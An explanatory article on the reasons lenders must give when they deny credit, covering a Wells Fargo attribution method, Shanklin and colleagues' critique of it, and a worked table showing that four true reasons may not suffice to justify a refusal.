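The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires a lender who used a credit score in refusing an application to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it. The limit rises to five if one of them is the number of inquiries (requests to see the applicant's credit report). These factors explain the score, and the CFPB specifies that listing them does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal.

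Neither rule requires the listed reasons to be sufficient. A principal reason is an important one, but several important reasons together may still not be enough to make the model refuse the application.

### One bank's method

Shanklin and colleagues examined a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. The method groups related inputs into factors and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. It then switches the factors from the reference values to the applicant's, one at a time, and averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The notice lists a fixed number of factors, starting with the one that has the largest average effect.

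The profile an applicant is compared with affects which factors look like failings. In their illustration, the Wells Fargo researchers used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the approval threshold, because applicants need to know why they were not approved.

The averages can also hide important factors. In one of their examples, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, splitting their joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the factors in the notice. If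 the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose score is more than 6 above the reference profile. The applicant's score is 9.5 above it, but the two factors in the notice account for only 5.5, so they are not sufficient for a refusal. Correcting either one alone would still leave the applicant above 6. Correcting the record of credit use would bring the score down to 5.5 above the profile and lead to approval, so the notice does not identify the single correction that would have changed the decision.

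Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone is not a complete solution either. Shanklin and colleagues point out that when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. The ranking would then attribute the penalty to neither factor. They conclude that a bank using the averages still has to justify them against the purposes of the notice.

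### Four true reasons that are not enough

A list can fall short even when no factors interact. Suppose a lender adds up the following numbers and refuses the application if the total is above 0:

| Factor | Contribution to refusal |
|---|---|
| Starting score | −4.0 |
| Steady job | −0.9 |
| High card balances | +1.4 |
| Recent late payment | +1.2 |
| Short credit history | +0.9 |
| Many recent inquiries | +0.8 |
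| High monthly loan payments | +0.7 |
| Recent change of address | +0.5 |
| No savings account | +0.4 |
| Total | +1.0 |

A notice with four reasons would list card balances, the late payment, credit history and inquiries. All four are true, and no other factor counted more heavily against the applicant. But they add up to 4.3, less than the 4.9 in the applicant's favour, so the lender would have approved the application if nothing else had counted against it. Adding the monthly loan payments brings the total to 5.0, which exceeds 4.9, so the support count is five.

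The lender could list five reasons, which Regulation B allows. The fifth contributes almost as much as the fourth, so there is little basis for calling only the fourth a principal reason. The lender could also combine card balances and monthly loan payments into a single reason, "level of debt". Four reasons would then be sufficient, but the applicant would not know which debt to reduce.

If the lender keeps the list to four, it can make a more modest claim about them. An honest notice could state:

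- These were the four largest of seven factors that counted against the application.
- They would not have led to a refusal without some of the others.
- With everything else unchanged, removing the effect of either the card balances or the late payment would have led to approval.

The last statement is true because the total, 1.0, is smaller than either of those two contributions but larger than any of the other five. The applicant can use it to decide which entries to check first for errors. It does not guarantee that a future application will succeed, since the applicant's other circumstances or the lender's model may have changed by then.
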